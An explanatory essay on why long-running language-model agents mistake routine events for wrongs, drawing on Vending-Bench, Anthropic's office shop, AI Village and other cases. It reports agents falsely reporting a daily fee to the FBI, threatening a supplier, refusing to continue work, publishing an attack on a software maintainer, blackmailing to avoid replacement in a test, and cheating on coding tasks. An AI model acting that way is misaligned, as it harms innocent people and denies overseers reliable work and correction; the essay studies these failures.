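# How failing language-model agents mistake routine events for wrongs done to them

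## What does it mean for an agent to read an event as a grievance?

In a simulation from early 2025, a language model ran a vending machine business and came to believe it had closed the business. When the machine's $2 daily fee kept leaving the business's account, the model wrote an email to the FBI reporting an "automated cyber financial crime". The simulation had charged the fee all along as an ordinary operating cost.

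Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, published excerpts from that run and several others that went wrong in related ways in *Vending-Bench* (2025). Their cases fit a wider pattern in which a language model working alone for days loses track of what has happened, then mistakes something routine, such as a fee or a late parcel, for a wrong someone has done to it. A grievance here is the agent's belief that someone has wronged it or is wronging it now. A misreading is the step of taking a routine event for such a wrong.

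### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines an agent as the system that repeatedly calls the model inside an environment. On each turn, a program gives the model its task and the recent history, and the model writes a next step. This is often a tool call, which is text in a fixed format requesting an action such as sending an email, reading a bank balance or clicking on a point on a screen. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls it crucial that the agent gets "ground truth" from its environment at every step, for instance from the results of its tool calls, because it has no other way to judge its progress.

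The model keeps no record of the run between calls. At each step it can use only what the program puts in its context window, which has limited space. Backlund and Petersson gave their agents the last 30,000 tokens of history (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Anything older was lost unless the agent had saved it in a scratchpad or one of two kinds of database. The agent writes these notes itself, so they are only as good as its understanding was when it wrote them.

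Developers have other ways of making room in the context window, and these also change what the agent can know about its own past. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes two. Compaction replaces the whole history with a summary, which loses detail by design. Tool-result clearing deletes old results but keeps the record that the agent made the call. After clearing, an agent can see that it checked the stock on Tuesday but not what it found. It can check the stock again, but it has to decide to do so.

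Unlike a shopkeeper, who would notice an empty shelf without meaning to, the vending machine agent never saw its machine. It learned of deliveries by email, and a second agent filled the shelves and told it how that had gone. Other agents work from screenshots. *Gemini 2.5* (Tulsyan, Klimovskiy and colleagues, 2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes an agent that played the video game Pokémon Blue from a picture of the screen and some data from the game's memory, with a summary replacing the record of its actions every hundred turns. It spent many hours looking for a packet of tea to give to a thirsty guard, though the tea exists only in a later remake of the game. False statements like this got into the agent's goals and summaries, where it read them back as information, and the report says such "context poisoning" could take very long to undo. The agent was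 badly wrong about its situation for hours but accused nobody, so an error alone is not enough to produce a grievance.

### From signal to action

The path from an event to an accusation has four steps.

1. A signal arrives. An environment signal is anything that reaches the agent from outside: an email, an account balance, an error message, a refusal, or silence where it expected an answer.
2. The agent forms a state belief, meaning whatever it now takes to be true of its situation ("the order has arrived").
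3. It attributes the event to someone's wrongdoing. It could also have put the event down to a delay, a fault or its own mistake.
4. It acts.

An invented case shows how an error can enter at each of these points. Suppose an agent manages a small firm's software subscriptions, and the owner asks it to cancel a design program that costs $40 a month. The agent fills in the cancellation form. The vendor then emails a link that the customer must click to confirm, but the agent never clicks it. The subscription continues, and on the first of the next month the bank feed shows a $40 charge.

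The input itself may be defective. For example, the tool that fetches the mail may cut every message off after a few lines, so the request to confirm never reaches the model. Or the bank may list the same $40 twice, once as pending and once as settled, so it looks like two charges. An agent can reason sensibly from input like this and still reach a wrong conclusion.

The agent may also have complete input but a false belief about the state of its environment, which is a state-tracking error. For example, it may have written "subscription cancelled" in its notes when it sent the form, recording an attempted cancellation as a completed one.

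Even after a real cancellation, a charge might be a final invoice or the result of a slow billing system, so it does not show that anyone did wrong. An agent that writes "the vendor is stealing from us" has assumed an intention without evidence, which psychologists studying people call hostile attribution. The agent can make the same mistake even when it has the facts right. Suppose it finds that the link in the vendor's cancellation email was never clicked, and concludes that the vendor buried the email on purpose. That suspicion is not absurd, because some companies do make cancelling hard, but one overlooked email does not establish it.

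Even an agent convinced that it has been robbed could ask the vendor's support desk about the charge, which would take little effort and probably settle the matter. If it instead disputes the charge with the bank and reports the vendor for fraud, it has made a further mistake, this time in choosing what to do. It has also changed what it will see next. The vendor responds to the dispute by suspending the account, and an agent whose notes already contain the word "stealing" may well take the suspension for retaliation. In this way, the agent's own responses can keep escalating the conflict without anyone on the other side meaning harm.

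If the agent had looked at the vendor's account page before the third step, it would have seen an active subscription awaiting confirmation. This would have been a re-check, which is a new observation, made before acting, that could show a state belief to be false. Rereading the notes would not count, because the mistake is in the notes.

### Misreadings and their neighbours

An angry email from an agent is not enough to show that it misread an event, because agents do get cheated. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs to put an agent nicknamed Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, says in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* that employees kept scamming Claudius. One got $200 out of it by claiming that it had earlier promised a discount.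 If Claudius had complained about that, it would have been justified, because the employee did cheat it.

Another episode from the same shop is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Project Vend* recounts how Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius grew suspicious of the firm and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". The set-up did involve some deception. Claudius had instructions to communicate by email but was actually using Slack, an office chat program, and Andon Labs was playing the wholesaler without telling it. A general suspicion that something was off would therefore have had some basis. The episode still looks like a misreading, because Claudius was reacting to a true correction, and the hidden arrangements do not make that correction a wrong.

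An agent can also blame itself, which is different from having a grievance. PC Gamer reported on a session in which Google's Gemini failed to fix a software bug, concluded that the bug was in its own brain and repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved between grievance and self-blame in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work on shared goals for months, each with its own computer. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, who write as outside observers and describe their account as far from rigorous, reports that the agent attributed its difficulties to "systemic hostility" and built up a vocabulary of named bugs. After the Village's director told the agents that the trouble was mainly user error, Gemini's memory described the named bugs as "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". It now blamed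 itself for the same failures. But during a later chess tournament, it accused the staff of not taking its bug reports seriously and withdrew.

Most tool errors lead to nothing of the kind. An agent notes that a page failed to load, tries again and moves on. Even a false report of a fault can be harmless in this sense, because it names a broken thing and no wrongdoer. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a summary of the same agent's time in the Village that Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote and that carries a warning about possible inaccuracies, has an example from November 2026. Gemini reported that a site's search and filters were "completely broken", then conceded that its way of testing them had been flawed. Taken alone, this is a state-tracking error and nothing more. What makes it hard to classify is the company it keeps. According to the same summary, the agent had earlier cried "sabotage" over other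 agents' innocent code changes and had written a "Hostile Environment Manifesto". With that history, "broken" may carry an accusation that the report does not spell out. (Some of its trouble with typing and with its browser was real, which does not make the sorting any easier.)

Finally, an agent can do something drastic even when it has its facts right and checking them again would only confirm them. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) includes a test in which an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's email that another system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time.

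The case of MJ Rathbun falls in between. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* is Scott Shambaugh's account of how this agent attacked him in a public post. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library matplotlib, had closed the agent's code change request under a rule that a human who understands the code must stand behind every contribution. The post correctly said that he had rejected the code because it came from an AI. But it also attributed his decision to "insecurity, plain and simple", and to a fear that software like the agent would make him worthless, without evidence for either. In terms of the four steps, the state belief was sound and the error began with the attribution. Readers who commented on Shambaugh's post disagree about whether the rule is fair, so the agent's complaint about the rule is better left out of the count of errors, but its claims about his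 motives belong there. It is less certain how far the agent came up with those claims unprompted. Shambaugh thought it likely that no human had told it to write the post, but when he published his account he did not know who was running it.

### What "panicked" and "felt scammed" can mean

CBS News writes that the vending machine agent "panicked" when it noticed the $2 fee, and quotes Graham saying that it "felt like it was being scammed". Both descriptions are based on a trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and results, which contains urgent emails in capital letters and a refusal to keep working. Backlund and Petersson, who had the trace, put the word "stressed" in quotation marks.

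Tulsyan and colleagues are similarly careful about their Pokémon player. They write that certain situations cause the model to simulate "panic", and they describe what they observed. When its Pokémon team's health ran low, the model's reasoning kept returning to the need to heal or escape, and for stretches of play it stopped using its route-finding tool. NDTV's headline, *Google's AI Chatbot Panics When Playing Video Game Meant For Children*, leaves out that the panic was simulated. The longer description of the model's behavior is more useful because anyone with the trace can check it.

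Even the trace may be inaccurate. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that the "thoughts" displayed for the Gemini agents are a smaller model's paraphrase of the real ones. In one instance, the displayed reasoning called rival agents "smug bastards" while the agent was congratulating them in the chat. If they are right, some of the resentment may come from the paraphrase.

Anthropic's researchers also found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words, and they could artificially strengthen or weaken these patterns. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that in the blackmail test, turning "desperate" up and "calm" down raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and the opposite adjustment lowered it to zero. In coding tasks, more "desperate" activity produced more cheating, sometimes while the written reasoning stayed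 composed, so composed reasoning does not show that such a pattern is inactive. Anthropic uses the term "functional emotions" and says that none of this shows whether models feel anything.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even this name is too strong. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while. They see no such changes in the model, only learned representations of emotional concepts that influence its output as any other part of the context would. Their objection to the name does not cast doubt on the effect on the blackmail rate. Neither side's argument applies directly to the fee case, because that agent ran on an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the published evidence about it is a trace.

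To say that an agent "panicked" can mean that it wrote urgent, repetitive text and acted hastily, and "felt scammed" can mean that it wrote that someone was cheating it and acted accordingly. Whether the agent experienced anything is an open question. "Believes" should be read in the same limited sense. An agent that sends its helper to put a delivery on the shelves believes the delivery has come, in that it acts as though it has.

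## How did a daily fee and a late delivery come to be reported as crimes?

The agent that wrote to the FBI had made three mistakes before it noticed the $2 fee. The first was about a delivery of goods for its machine. Another agent in the same tests made a similar mistake and threatened its supplier for months of simulated time.

Both cases come from the February 2025 paper in which Backlund and Petersson introduced their test, Vending-Bench. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic has long since replaced, and newer models soon stopped failing the test in this way. The cases are still worth studying closely because many of the agents' messages were published, with their numbers, so readers can follow how each accusation grew.

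### The simulated business

Backlund and Petersson wanted to know whether a model could keep a simple job going for a long time, so they had it run a vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep the machine at its location. The machine has six slots for small items and six for large ones. To make money, the agent has to find wholesalers with a search engine, order from them by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash.

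The agent's job is not hard. One person with no preparation took the agent's place for five hours, working through a chat interface, and finished with $844. Backlund said that any adult could do the job in *Autonomous Organizations*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

Another language model, GPT-4o, plays the suppliers. It writes their replies using real facts about each company found by a search tool, and the agent receives them the next day. An order must include the products, quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. A few days later the goods reach storage, the agent gets an email about the delivery, and it has its helper agent move the goods to the machine.

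Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody had set the suppliers up to be difficult. Their instructions were essentially to act as a supplier of the product and answer emails accordingly. So the designers had not planted any fraud for an agent to discover.

Time in the simulation moves when the agent acts. Each tool call takes between five minutes and five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning, when it gets a list of what it sold and any new email. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. If the model replies without calling a tool, the program inserts a fixed line telling it to continue on its mission by using its tools.

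Backlund and Petersson ran nine models through the test five times each. Giving one of the models more than the usual 30,000 tokens of history made its results worse. Results varied widely even between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that had broken down while running the vending machine, also had the highest average final net worth, at $2,218. In its best run, it tracked its stock of each product and worked out that it sold more at weekends. In its worst, it sold nothing and ended with $476.

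### A delivery date is not a delivery

When the agent places an order, it gets a confirmation email with the expected delivery date. Suppose that date is a Thursday. The goods may not arrive until the afternoon, but on Thursday morning the agent assumes they are already in storage and asks its helper to fill the machine. The helper reports an error because the goods are not there.

Backlund and Petersson found this pattern behind most of the failures they examined among the stronger models, whichever company had made the model. The agents differed in what they did next.

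The helper's error report is accurate, and at this point it is the signal most likely to correct the agent's mistake. The obvious reading is that the goods have not arrived yet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems instead to have kept assuming that they had arrived, so it explained the error as a system failure, which was a second false belief.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and go on believing that an order is missing after it has arrived. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this when it checked storage too early, found nothing and did not check again. In both cases the agent treats one moment as conclusive, either the morning of the due date or the time of its only check.

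The agent could have fixed this by waiting for the email saying that the goods were in storage, or by checking the storage again later. Every tool call moves the clock forward, so doing other work for a few hours could have been enough.

One could fairly object that the test sets something of a trap. The email gives a date but no hour, which will repeatedly mislead an agent that always starts work in the morning, and a clearer email would probably have prevented some of the trouble. Petersson answered a similar complaint, about the reminder to continue the mission, by telling The Cognitive Revolution that if models fail because of something so silly, "that's information". This seems right as a defence of a benchmark, but the ambiguity still matters in explaining why agents accuse people. These agents had a real order and a real delivery date, and they were wrong by a few hours.

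### The closed business

The run that ended with a report to the FBI was the shortest of the five with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about 18 simulated days. The agent kept failing to restock because it tried too early. It also mistakenly thought it would fail after ten days without a sale, when the real condition was ten days in a row without paying the daily fee.

The agent had more than $470 in the bank, enough to pay the fee for over 230 more days, but by its own rule it was almost out of time.

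At message 190, the agent searched the web for emergency contact procedures and a way to reach a CEO or CTO. At message 193, it wrote to an "Executive Team", claiming that it had tried every technical and operational channel and received no response. Neither that team nor the vending machine support staff it had been looking for existed. So far it had asked for help and accused nobody. At message 245, it sent a formal notice to "All Concerned Parties" that the business would close in less than 24 hours because of "complete system failure".

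By message 311, the agent was treating the closure as a fact. It gave an official termination date of February 15, 2025, said that it had stopped all operations and asked for its funds back. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the agent felt it was failing and wanted to give up and keep its remaining money. But he and Backlund had not built a way to do that, and the agent's emails announcing a closure had not changed the business. The machine was still at its location, and the next daily fee came due as usual.

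The whole accusation depends on this mistake. The business was open, and the fee was the rent. If the business had closed, a further charge would have been wrong and a complaint about it reasonable.

In that complaint, message 311, the agent reported "unauthorized fee charges" to what it took to be its financial, technical, legal and executive departments. At message 359 it complained to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, now describing an automated theft carried out through a "compromised vending machine system". No observation had suggested a break-in. The agent seems to have added one because this sort of crime, unlike a billing error, requires an intruder.

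After that the agent stopped working, so the program sent its standard reminder. The agent refused at message 391, writing that the business was dead, the FBI had all the assets and "only crimes are occurring". It answered the next printed reminder, at message 410, with an imitation of an entry in a federal crime database. The entry cited the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and listed attempts to "continue non-existent mission" among the possible offences. The agent had now misread a second routine signal, treating an automatic request to carry on as evidence of a crime.

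At message 430 the agent declared the business impossible under the laws of physics, and at 471 it announced "complete silence". The program was still sending the reminder at message 1075, and the agent's last reply is blank. Petersson thinks the reminder may have been one reason for such failures, since the same input keeps coming back and "creates some kind of weird dynamic". It may well have helped to keep the agent stuck in the same position, because each reminder gave the agent another occasion to restate that position, and the agent could then read the statement in its own history. The reminder cannot have caused the delivery error or the wrong rule.

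The crime database entry also contains some accounts. It lists $24 as stolen, $476 as "under attack" and $2 as the daily theft. The arithmetic is sound:

12 × $2 = $24, and $500 − $24 = $476.

The agent knew how much money had gone, how much was left and how fast it was leaving. It even called the charge a "daily fee" at message 311. Its ledger was right and only the label was wrong. The two amounts add up to the starting balance, which suggests that the agent had come to count every fee since the first day as stolen, including those it had paid while it still considered itself in business. (The figures also seem to leave no room for a paid order, although the agent had been waiting for one. It is unclear how that fits together.)

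The agent therefore needed to check its belief that the business had closed. It could have asked its helper to look at the machine, which had not moved. Checking the bank balance again would not have helped, because it would have shown the same $24 missing.

### The order that had already arrived

Claude 3.5 Haiku ordered goods from a vendor named Adrian Everett, who charged its account and sent them. The agent checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that Everett had taken the money and sent nothing. It did not revise this conclusion after the goods arrived.

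The agent thought it had paid $272.50 for nothing, and a customer in that position would reasonably complain and ask for a refund. But it wrote to Everett every day, and its demands became more and more extreme. It first gave 30 days' notice of legal action, then gradually shortened the notice to one second. Everett could not have met that deadline, because suppliers' replies in the simulation arrived only the next day.

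The agent demanded $30,926.50 in its one-second notice. On day 124 of its dispute, it put its damages at $54,520.50. The agent itemized the first total, but the breakdown of the second is a reconstruction that assumes the agent left the refund unchanged and kept adding $2 a day.

| | After 77 days | After 124 days |
|---|---|---|
| Refund for the order | $272.50 | $272.50 |
| Daily fees | $154.00 | $248.00 |
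| "Total business destruction" | $30,500.00 | $54,000.00 |
| Total | $30,926.50 | $54,520.50 |

Only the refund would have been owed if Everett had really kept the goods. The fees were the ordinary cost of the location, and the agent would have paid them even with a full machine. Almost 99% of the first total is for the destruction of the business, and that amount matches nothing in the agent's accounts. The second total leaves exactly $54,000 for the same item, which suggests that the agent was picking round numbers.

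The agent's business was still in real trouble. After a $272.50 order it would have had $227.50 left, enough for 113 days of fees if it bought nothing more and sold nothing. Backlund and Petersson report that the fee used up its funds by the end of the run. The agent could see day by day that it was going broke, but it mistook the cause, which was that it had goods to sell and was not selling them.

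In the same notice, the agent calls Everett's response "deliberately evasive", so Everett had evidently replied. Backlund and Petersson do not print the reply, so it is hard to say how the vendor dealt with the complaint. A supplier who has shipped an order would normally say so, and a customer who is certain that nothing came could see this as evasion. Whatever the reply was, the agent had no evidence of the vendor's intention and so no basis for writing "deliberately".

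Later in the run, the agent began giving orders to its helper as well as writing to Everett. It told the helper to prepare a small claims court filing, a press release, a social media campaign and a legal brief exposing "intentional economic destruction". The helper could do none of this, because its tools only let it stock the machine, set prices, collect cash and count the stock. If the agent had asked it to restock instead, the goods would have gone on sale and there would have been no reason for the dispute. At message 1781, the agent repeated much the same legal instructions to the helper at greater length, adding the word "quantum" throughout.

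(The paper gives two numbers for the one-second notice, 1460 and 1081, so its exact place in the sequence is uncertain.)

### The same mistake without an accusation

Other agents made mistakes about their deliveries without blaming anyone. In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini also assumed that goods had arrived when they were still on the way. Like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it looked for someone who could fix the problem, but it did not report a crime. The run failed because the agent began writing sentences such as "I'll now advance the simulation to the next day" instead of calling the tool that would have done so. It continued for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended.

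Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't understand that its orders had not arrived yet, and it gave up. At message 1729 it wrote that it was down to its last few dollars and hoping for a miracle, although about half of its starting money was still in the account. It could have checked the balance with one tool call. It was more wrong about its money than the agent that wrote to the FBI, whose sums were correct, but it concluded only that the business was failing.

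In its second-shortest run, the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, blamed poor sales on a bad location. The agent was selling little because it had not understood how to stock its machine. It looked into the permits it would need for a new spot, tried to get a tax number for the business and set up meetings with vendors about other sites. Its mistake wasted a lot of effort, but it had not accused anyone of wrongdoing, so it had nobody to threaten.

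Gemini 2.0 Flash is the one that recovered. At message 245 it declared that its business had failed and that it could not continue. At message 970 it was begging for something to do and offering to search for cat videos. It then began writing about itself in the third person, as a character in a story. At message 1002 this character listlessly checked its inbox, expecting another shipping notice for products it could not access. At message 1081 it reread an email and this time noticed from the date that the email had arrived after its attempt to stock the machine.

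If the delivery email was dated after the failed attempt, the goods had not been there at the time of the attempt but were there now. The agent asked its helper to restock, which worked, and it made some sales. The email had been in its inbox for some time, but the agent had not compared the order of the two events before. Unlike the agent's own notes, the date did not depend on what the agent believed. It is less clear why the agent looked at the date just then. Telling a story may have made it describe the email afresh, but a single run cannot show that.

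Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the Anthropic models were all "very emotional", Haiku even more than Sonnet, while the Gemini models "just kind of got depressed". The printed messages fit that description but are weak evidence for it. Each model had only five runs, and Backlund and Petersson chose the excerpts to illustrate how runs go wrong, without counting how many ended in an accusation. The Sonnet agent that went looking for a new location also shows that one model can react to poor sales in more than one way.

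In both runs where the agent made accusations, a false belief left it with a payment that seemed to have no honest explanation. One was a fee for a business that the agent thought no longer existed, and the other was a charge for goods that it thought had never come. Gemini 1.5 Pro's belief that it was out of money gave no such reason to suspect anyone, and neither did the belief in a bad location. The o3-mini run fits this pattern less well, because that agent thought it had goods it could not get at, which might have been a reason to suspect somebody, yet it kept looking for help. A payment that looks unjustified may make an accusation more likely, but there are too few runs to tell by how much.

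### The story on television

Most people who know about the FBI email probably learned of it from a source other than the paper. CBS News told the story in connection with a *60 Minutes* interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) dates the interview to November 2025. In the CBS version, which includes Logan Graham's account, the agent went ten days without sales, decided to shut the business down, noticed that the $2 fee was still being charged and tried to contact the FBI.

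The short version leaves out that the agent tried to unpack a delivery a few hours early and that it had the ten-day rule wrong. Without those facts, closing the business looks like a sensible response to bad trade, and the reaction to the fee looks like the first thing to go wrong. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the agent had a suspicious temperament. In Backlund and Petersson, the fee comes near the end of a series of errors, each of which made the next one easier to commit.

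Petersson also leaves out the delivery when he tells the story in *Reality*, a 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast. He starts with the agent giving up, and says it wrote to the FBI first and turned to capital letters and urgent notices about unauthorized charges when the FBI did not respond. The printed messages are in a different order. The agent put "URGENT" at the head of an email at message 193, wrote the urgent notice about charges at message 311, and wrote to the FBI at message 359. The FBI's silence may have affected what the agent wrote later, but it cannot explain the urgent tone of the earlier messages.

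CBS News adds that the emails were "never actually sent", while the paper shows the agent calling its email tool and addressing the message to the FBI. These accounts can both be true because the agent was working in a simulation where only suppliers could reply. Petersson told Latent Space that he and Backlund had not programmed any way for the FBI to respond. This matters greatly for judging the harm, since no investigator ever had to read the report. It makes little difference to understanding the agent's behavior, because the agent believed it was sending the message and went on to act as though the FBI had the case.

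Two smaller details in the broadcast version are also misleading. CBS News calls the simulated agent "Claudius", the name of the agent in the office shop, but Anthropic used a later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, for the shop. CBS News also reports that "administrators" told the agent to continue its mission, but the only reply was the automatic reminder. A person might have told the agent that the business was still open, information that was missing from the reminder.

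Graham took the refusal to continue as a sign that the agent "has a sense of moral responsibility", and his interviewer, Anderson Cooper, said it also showed moral outrage. The messages do read that way, but the agent refused on the grounds that the business no longer existed and the FBI had its assets. If those claims had been true, leaving everything to the police would have been defensible. In fact, the agent still had a machine to fill and $476 to spend on stock.

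## How did one agent come to believe that an adversary was sabotaging its computer?

Unlike the agents in the vending machine test, which began each run with an empty memory, the agents in AI Village keep their memories, so a mistaken belief can last for months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro joined the Village in April 2025 and soon began to report its own misclicks as software bugs. In 2026 it wrote a manifesto about a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system", according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*. The other agents persuaded it to retract the manifesto in one afternoon, and then it went back to reporting bugs.

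### How the Village works

AI Digest, the charity that runs the Village, started it in April 2025 with four agents and now has more than fifteen. Its director, Adam Binksmith, describes the set-up in *How the AI Village works*. Each agent has a Linux computer with internet access, an email account and a place in a group chat. Every week or so the staff set a new goal, such as organizing an event. After each click, the agent gets a new screenshot. If the click landed slightly off target, the screenshot shows the result without marking it as a miss.

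About every 40 actions, the agent gets a prompt to write down what it wants to remember. It then starts a new session with these notes, which it shortens when they grow too long. It can also send questions about past days to another model that reads the old chat, but it first has to realize that something is missing. The staff rarely step in. They send a message at the start of each goal and perhaps one to four more during the week.

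AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* holds over a million computer actions with screenshots and about 165,000 memory entries, but AI Digest reviews each request for access by hand. Most of the published story comes from posts by the staff, notes by enthusiasts such as Kozobarich and Horwitz, and summaries that Claude models wrote. According to the dataset's documentation, these summaries contain inaccuracies because the models wrote them without seeing inside the computer sessions. For example, according to an inaccurate summary on AI Digest's timeline, technical trouble kept Gemini from ever listing a product in a sales contest in the summer of 2025, but the staff's notes record that it listed a T-shirt and sold four.

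### The plea from a trapped AI

That contest began on June 26, 2025. Each agent had to open an online merchandise store, and the one with the most profit would win. Gemini later wrote about its experience in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, and the staff added corrections to the piece.

Gemini first blamed Firefox's password manager for blocking a sign-up form, but the staff noted that the password manager was not at fault. Then a "Publish" button did not respond, and a drawing program, XPaint, opened whenever Gemini tried to continue. Later, Gemini could not open its own files, and its terminal, browser and email all seemed to fail. The staff attributed most of these problems to misclicks and incorrectly completed forms. For example, XPaint may have opened because Gemini clicked the wrong icon.

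The staff acknowledge that the software connecting Gemini to its terminal had a real fault at one point, but they don't say how long it lasted. That fault would have made the dozen imaginary ones look more plausible, especially in notes that recorded them all the same way.

On July 9, Gemini published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help" on a simple blogging site. *Why we need a machine sociology #5* (Carrigan, 2026) reproduces the opening, where Gemini blames "a fundamentally broken environment" and says it hopes the AI Digest team will see the message. Gemini had made a state-tracking error, but it accused nobody and still regarded the staff as people who would help.

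Gemini had emailed the help desk before it published the plea, and had ignored the reply. It also already had a store, which had been open for most of a week according to the staff's dates.

The next day, two staff members found that Gemini was clicking on the wrong things because it was not properly using a tool that looks up the coordinates of an item on the screen. They also restarted its computer. Gemini uploaded its T-shirt very soon afterwards, with five days of the contest left. It is hard to say how much the advice and the restart each helped. The diagnosis evidently convinced the staff, because the prompt for Gemini agents now includes an instruction to use the coordinate tool before every click. The prompt also forbids clicking and typing in the same step, since text typed after an unseen misclick can end up anywhere.

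In its write-up, Gemini called the correction humbling. It also continued to describe "catastrophic system failures" and proposed giving its $22 profit to a browser stability project.

### Bugs with names

Shoshannah Tekofsky, who helps run the Village, uses an example in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* (2025) to explain why such corrections fade. An agent's notes record 37 errors in the user interface, so the agent expects its next misclick to be another. If a human then says the interface is fine, the agent adds that one line to a file that already lists 38 errors. When the agent condenses the file, it is likely to keep the errors as the main lesson. Gemini's notes did come to include reminders not to get discouraged or blame outside causes for technical problems, but the bug reports continued.

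In September 2025 the agents were supposed to spend a week debating each other. On the third day Binksmith told them that almost all of the bugs they had reported were their own mistakes, but they still spent the last two days building bug trackers. AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges* reports that the agents could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they tested, which Claude Opus 4.1 took as strong support for Binksmith's claim. It is reasonable support, though a real fault can be intermittent, and two agents can make the same wrong click. Gemini kept trying to file a report on the state of the platform, and took its failure to get the report through as further proof that the platform was unstable.

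By December, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an "Atlas of Friction", a catalogue that it and the newer Gemini 3 Pro filled with entries such as "The Toast Blockade" and "The Dock Trap". The first was probably a button covered by a toast, which is a small pop-up notice, and the second a missed icon in the dock, a row of program icons. Kozobarich and Horwitz, writing in February 2026, quote more loaded language from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It called its environment "uniquely and quantifiably more hostile" than those of its peers and wrote of "adaptive security barriers", a phrase that implies somebody was adapting them. The quotations are undated, so it is unclear exactly when its language changed.

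Binksmith intervened again on December 9, writing that the agents had caused unexpected behavior themselves "in the vast majority of cases" and that the two Geminis were especially prone to misreading their mistakes (AI Digest, *Each agent*, 2025). After this correction, Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed itself for the bugs it had named. It recorded the message in its memory as "The Day 252 Operational Reset: The Great Misinterpretation", adding another named event to the same dramatic history.

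The reset lasted ten days at most. *Why AI Systems Can't Help Developing Personalities* (Pillay, 2026) dates Gemini's withdrawal from the chess tournament to Day 262, or December 19. Gemini had asked the staff for help with "game-breaking bugs" on the final day, and they suggested that it work around them. This was a reasonable answer with so little time left, but Gemini, which had begged the same team for help in July, called it "deeply disappointing" and appointed itself the tournament's historian.

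### How the belief reached other agents

Every agent reads the group chat before it acts, so when Gemini announced there that the interface was broken, the other agents read this alongside their own screenshots. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, reports that these claims led other agents to doubt their own computers. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, some Claude agents stopped attempting tasks they could have done. At various times agents also came to believe that the staff were deceiving them about the bugs, and once that the staff had not spoken to them for two months. These reports are impressions from many hours of watching and include no counts, but the staff and the two outside observers describe much the same thing.

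*The Best Lack All Conviction* (Davis, 2025) describes a case that did not involve Gemini and shows the mechanism in more detail, because the person whose comment started it recorded the times. Claude Opus 4.5 tells the other agents that it has answered a reader's comment on its blog. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly thinks the comment is on its own blog, looks there, finds nothing, and announces at 10:54 a.m. that the comment does not seem to exist. Four minutes later, Opus works out that the comment would be on its own post and goes to look. It clicks on a comment icon, gets an empty reply form, and concludes that it had only imagined answering.

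Opus then posted a new reply and found the earlier one beside it. It still published an essay about having hallucinated, and withdrew the claim only after a reader objected. Opus had known where the comment was and did check, but the screen was ambiguous and Opus had just received a confident, false report of what it would find.

The agents were not always wrong. Tekofsky describes how, in August 2025, they could not find a spreadsheet for one of their own projects and asked the staff about it. The staff could not find it either and assumed that the agents had made it up, while the agents suspected the staff of misleading them. OpenAI's o3 had in fact created the spreadsheet and forgotten to name it. The agents had no good reason to suspect bad faith, but the staff's standard explanation was false this time, and an agent that remembered the episode would have some grounds for doubting the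 staff's next explanation.

### Gemini 3 Pro's version

Gemini 3 Pro had the same suspicion but responded to it differently. It called its tasks "operations", and Kozobarich and Horwitz report that it believed the Village "evolves specific resistances" against it. Tekofsky told Pillay that the older model thought the world was against it and that it might as well give up, while the newer one tried to figure out what to do.

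After Binksmith's message in December, Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce its bugs. Kozobarich and Horwitz take this as a refusal to accept Binksmith's word. It was also a proper re-check, because someone else was using the mouse. When the volunteer could not reproduce the bugs, Gemini 3 Pro accepted the result and wrote a guide with the rule "The environment is stable. We are clumsy." But in its memory, it recorded that it had exposed the bugs as false by itself, and did not mention Binksmith.

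The agent also once imagined a hidden person who was not an enemy. When its buttons responded slowly during the chess tournament, it decided that a human must be pressing them for it and getting tired, as Tekofsky recalls in Thing of Things' *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*. It used the Village's tool for requesting human help to ask the person to have a cup of coffee.

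### A game with real saboteurs

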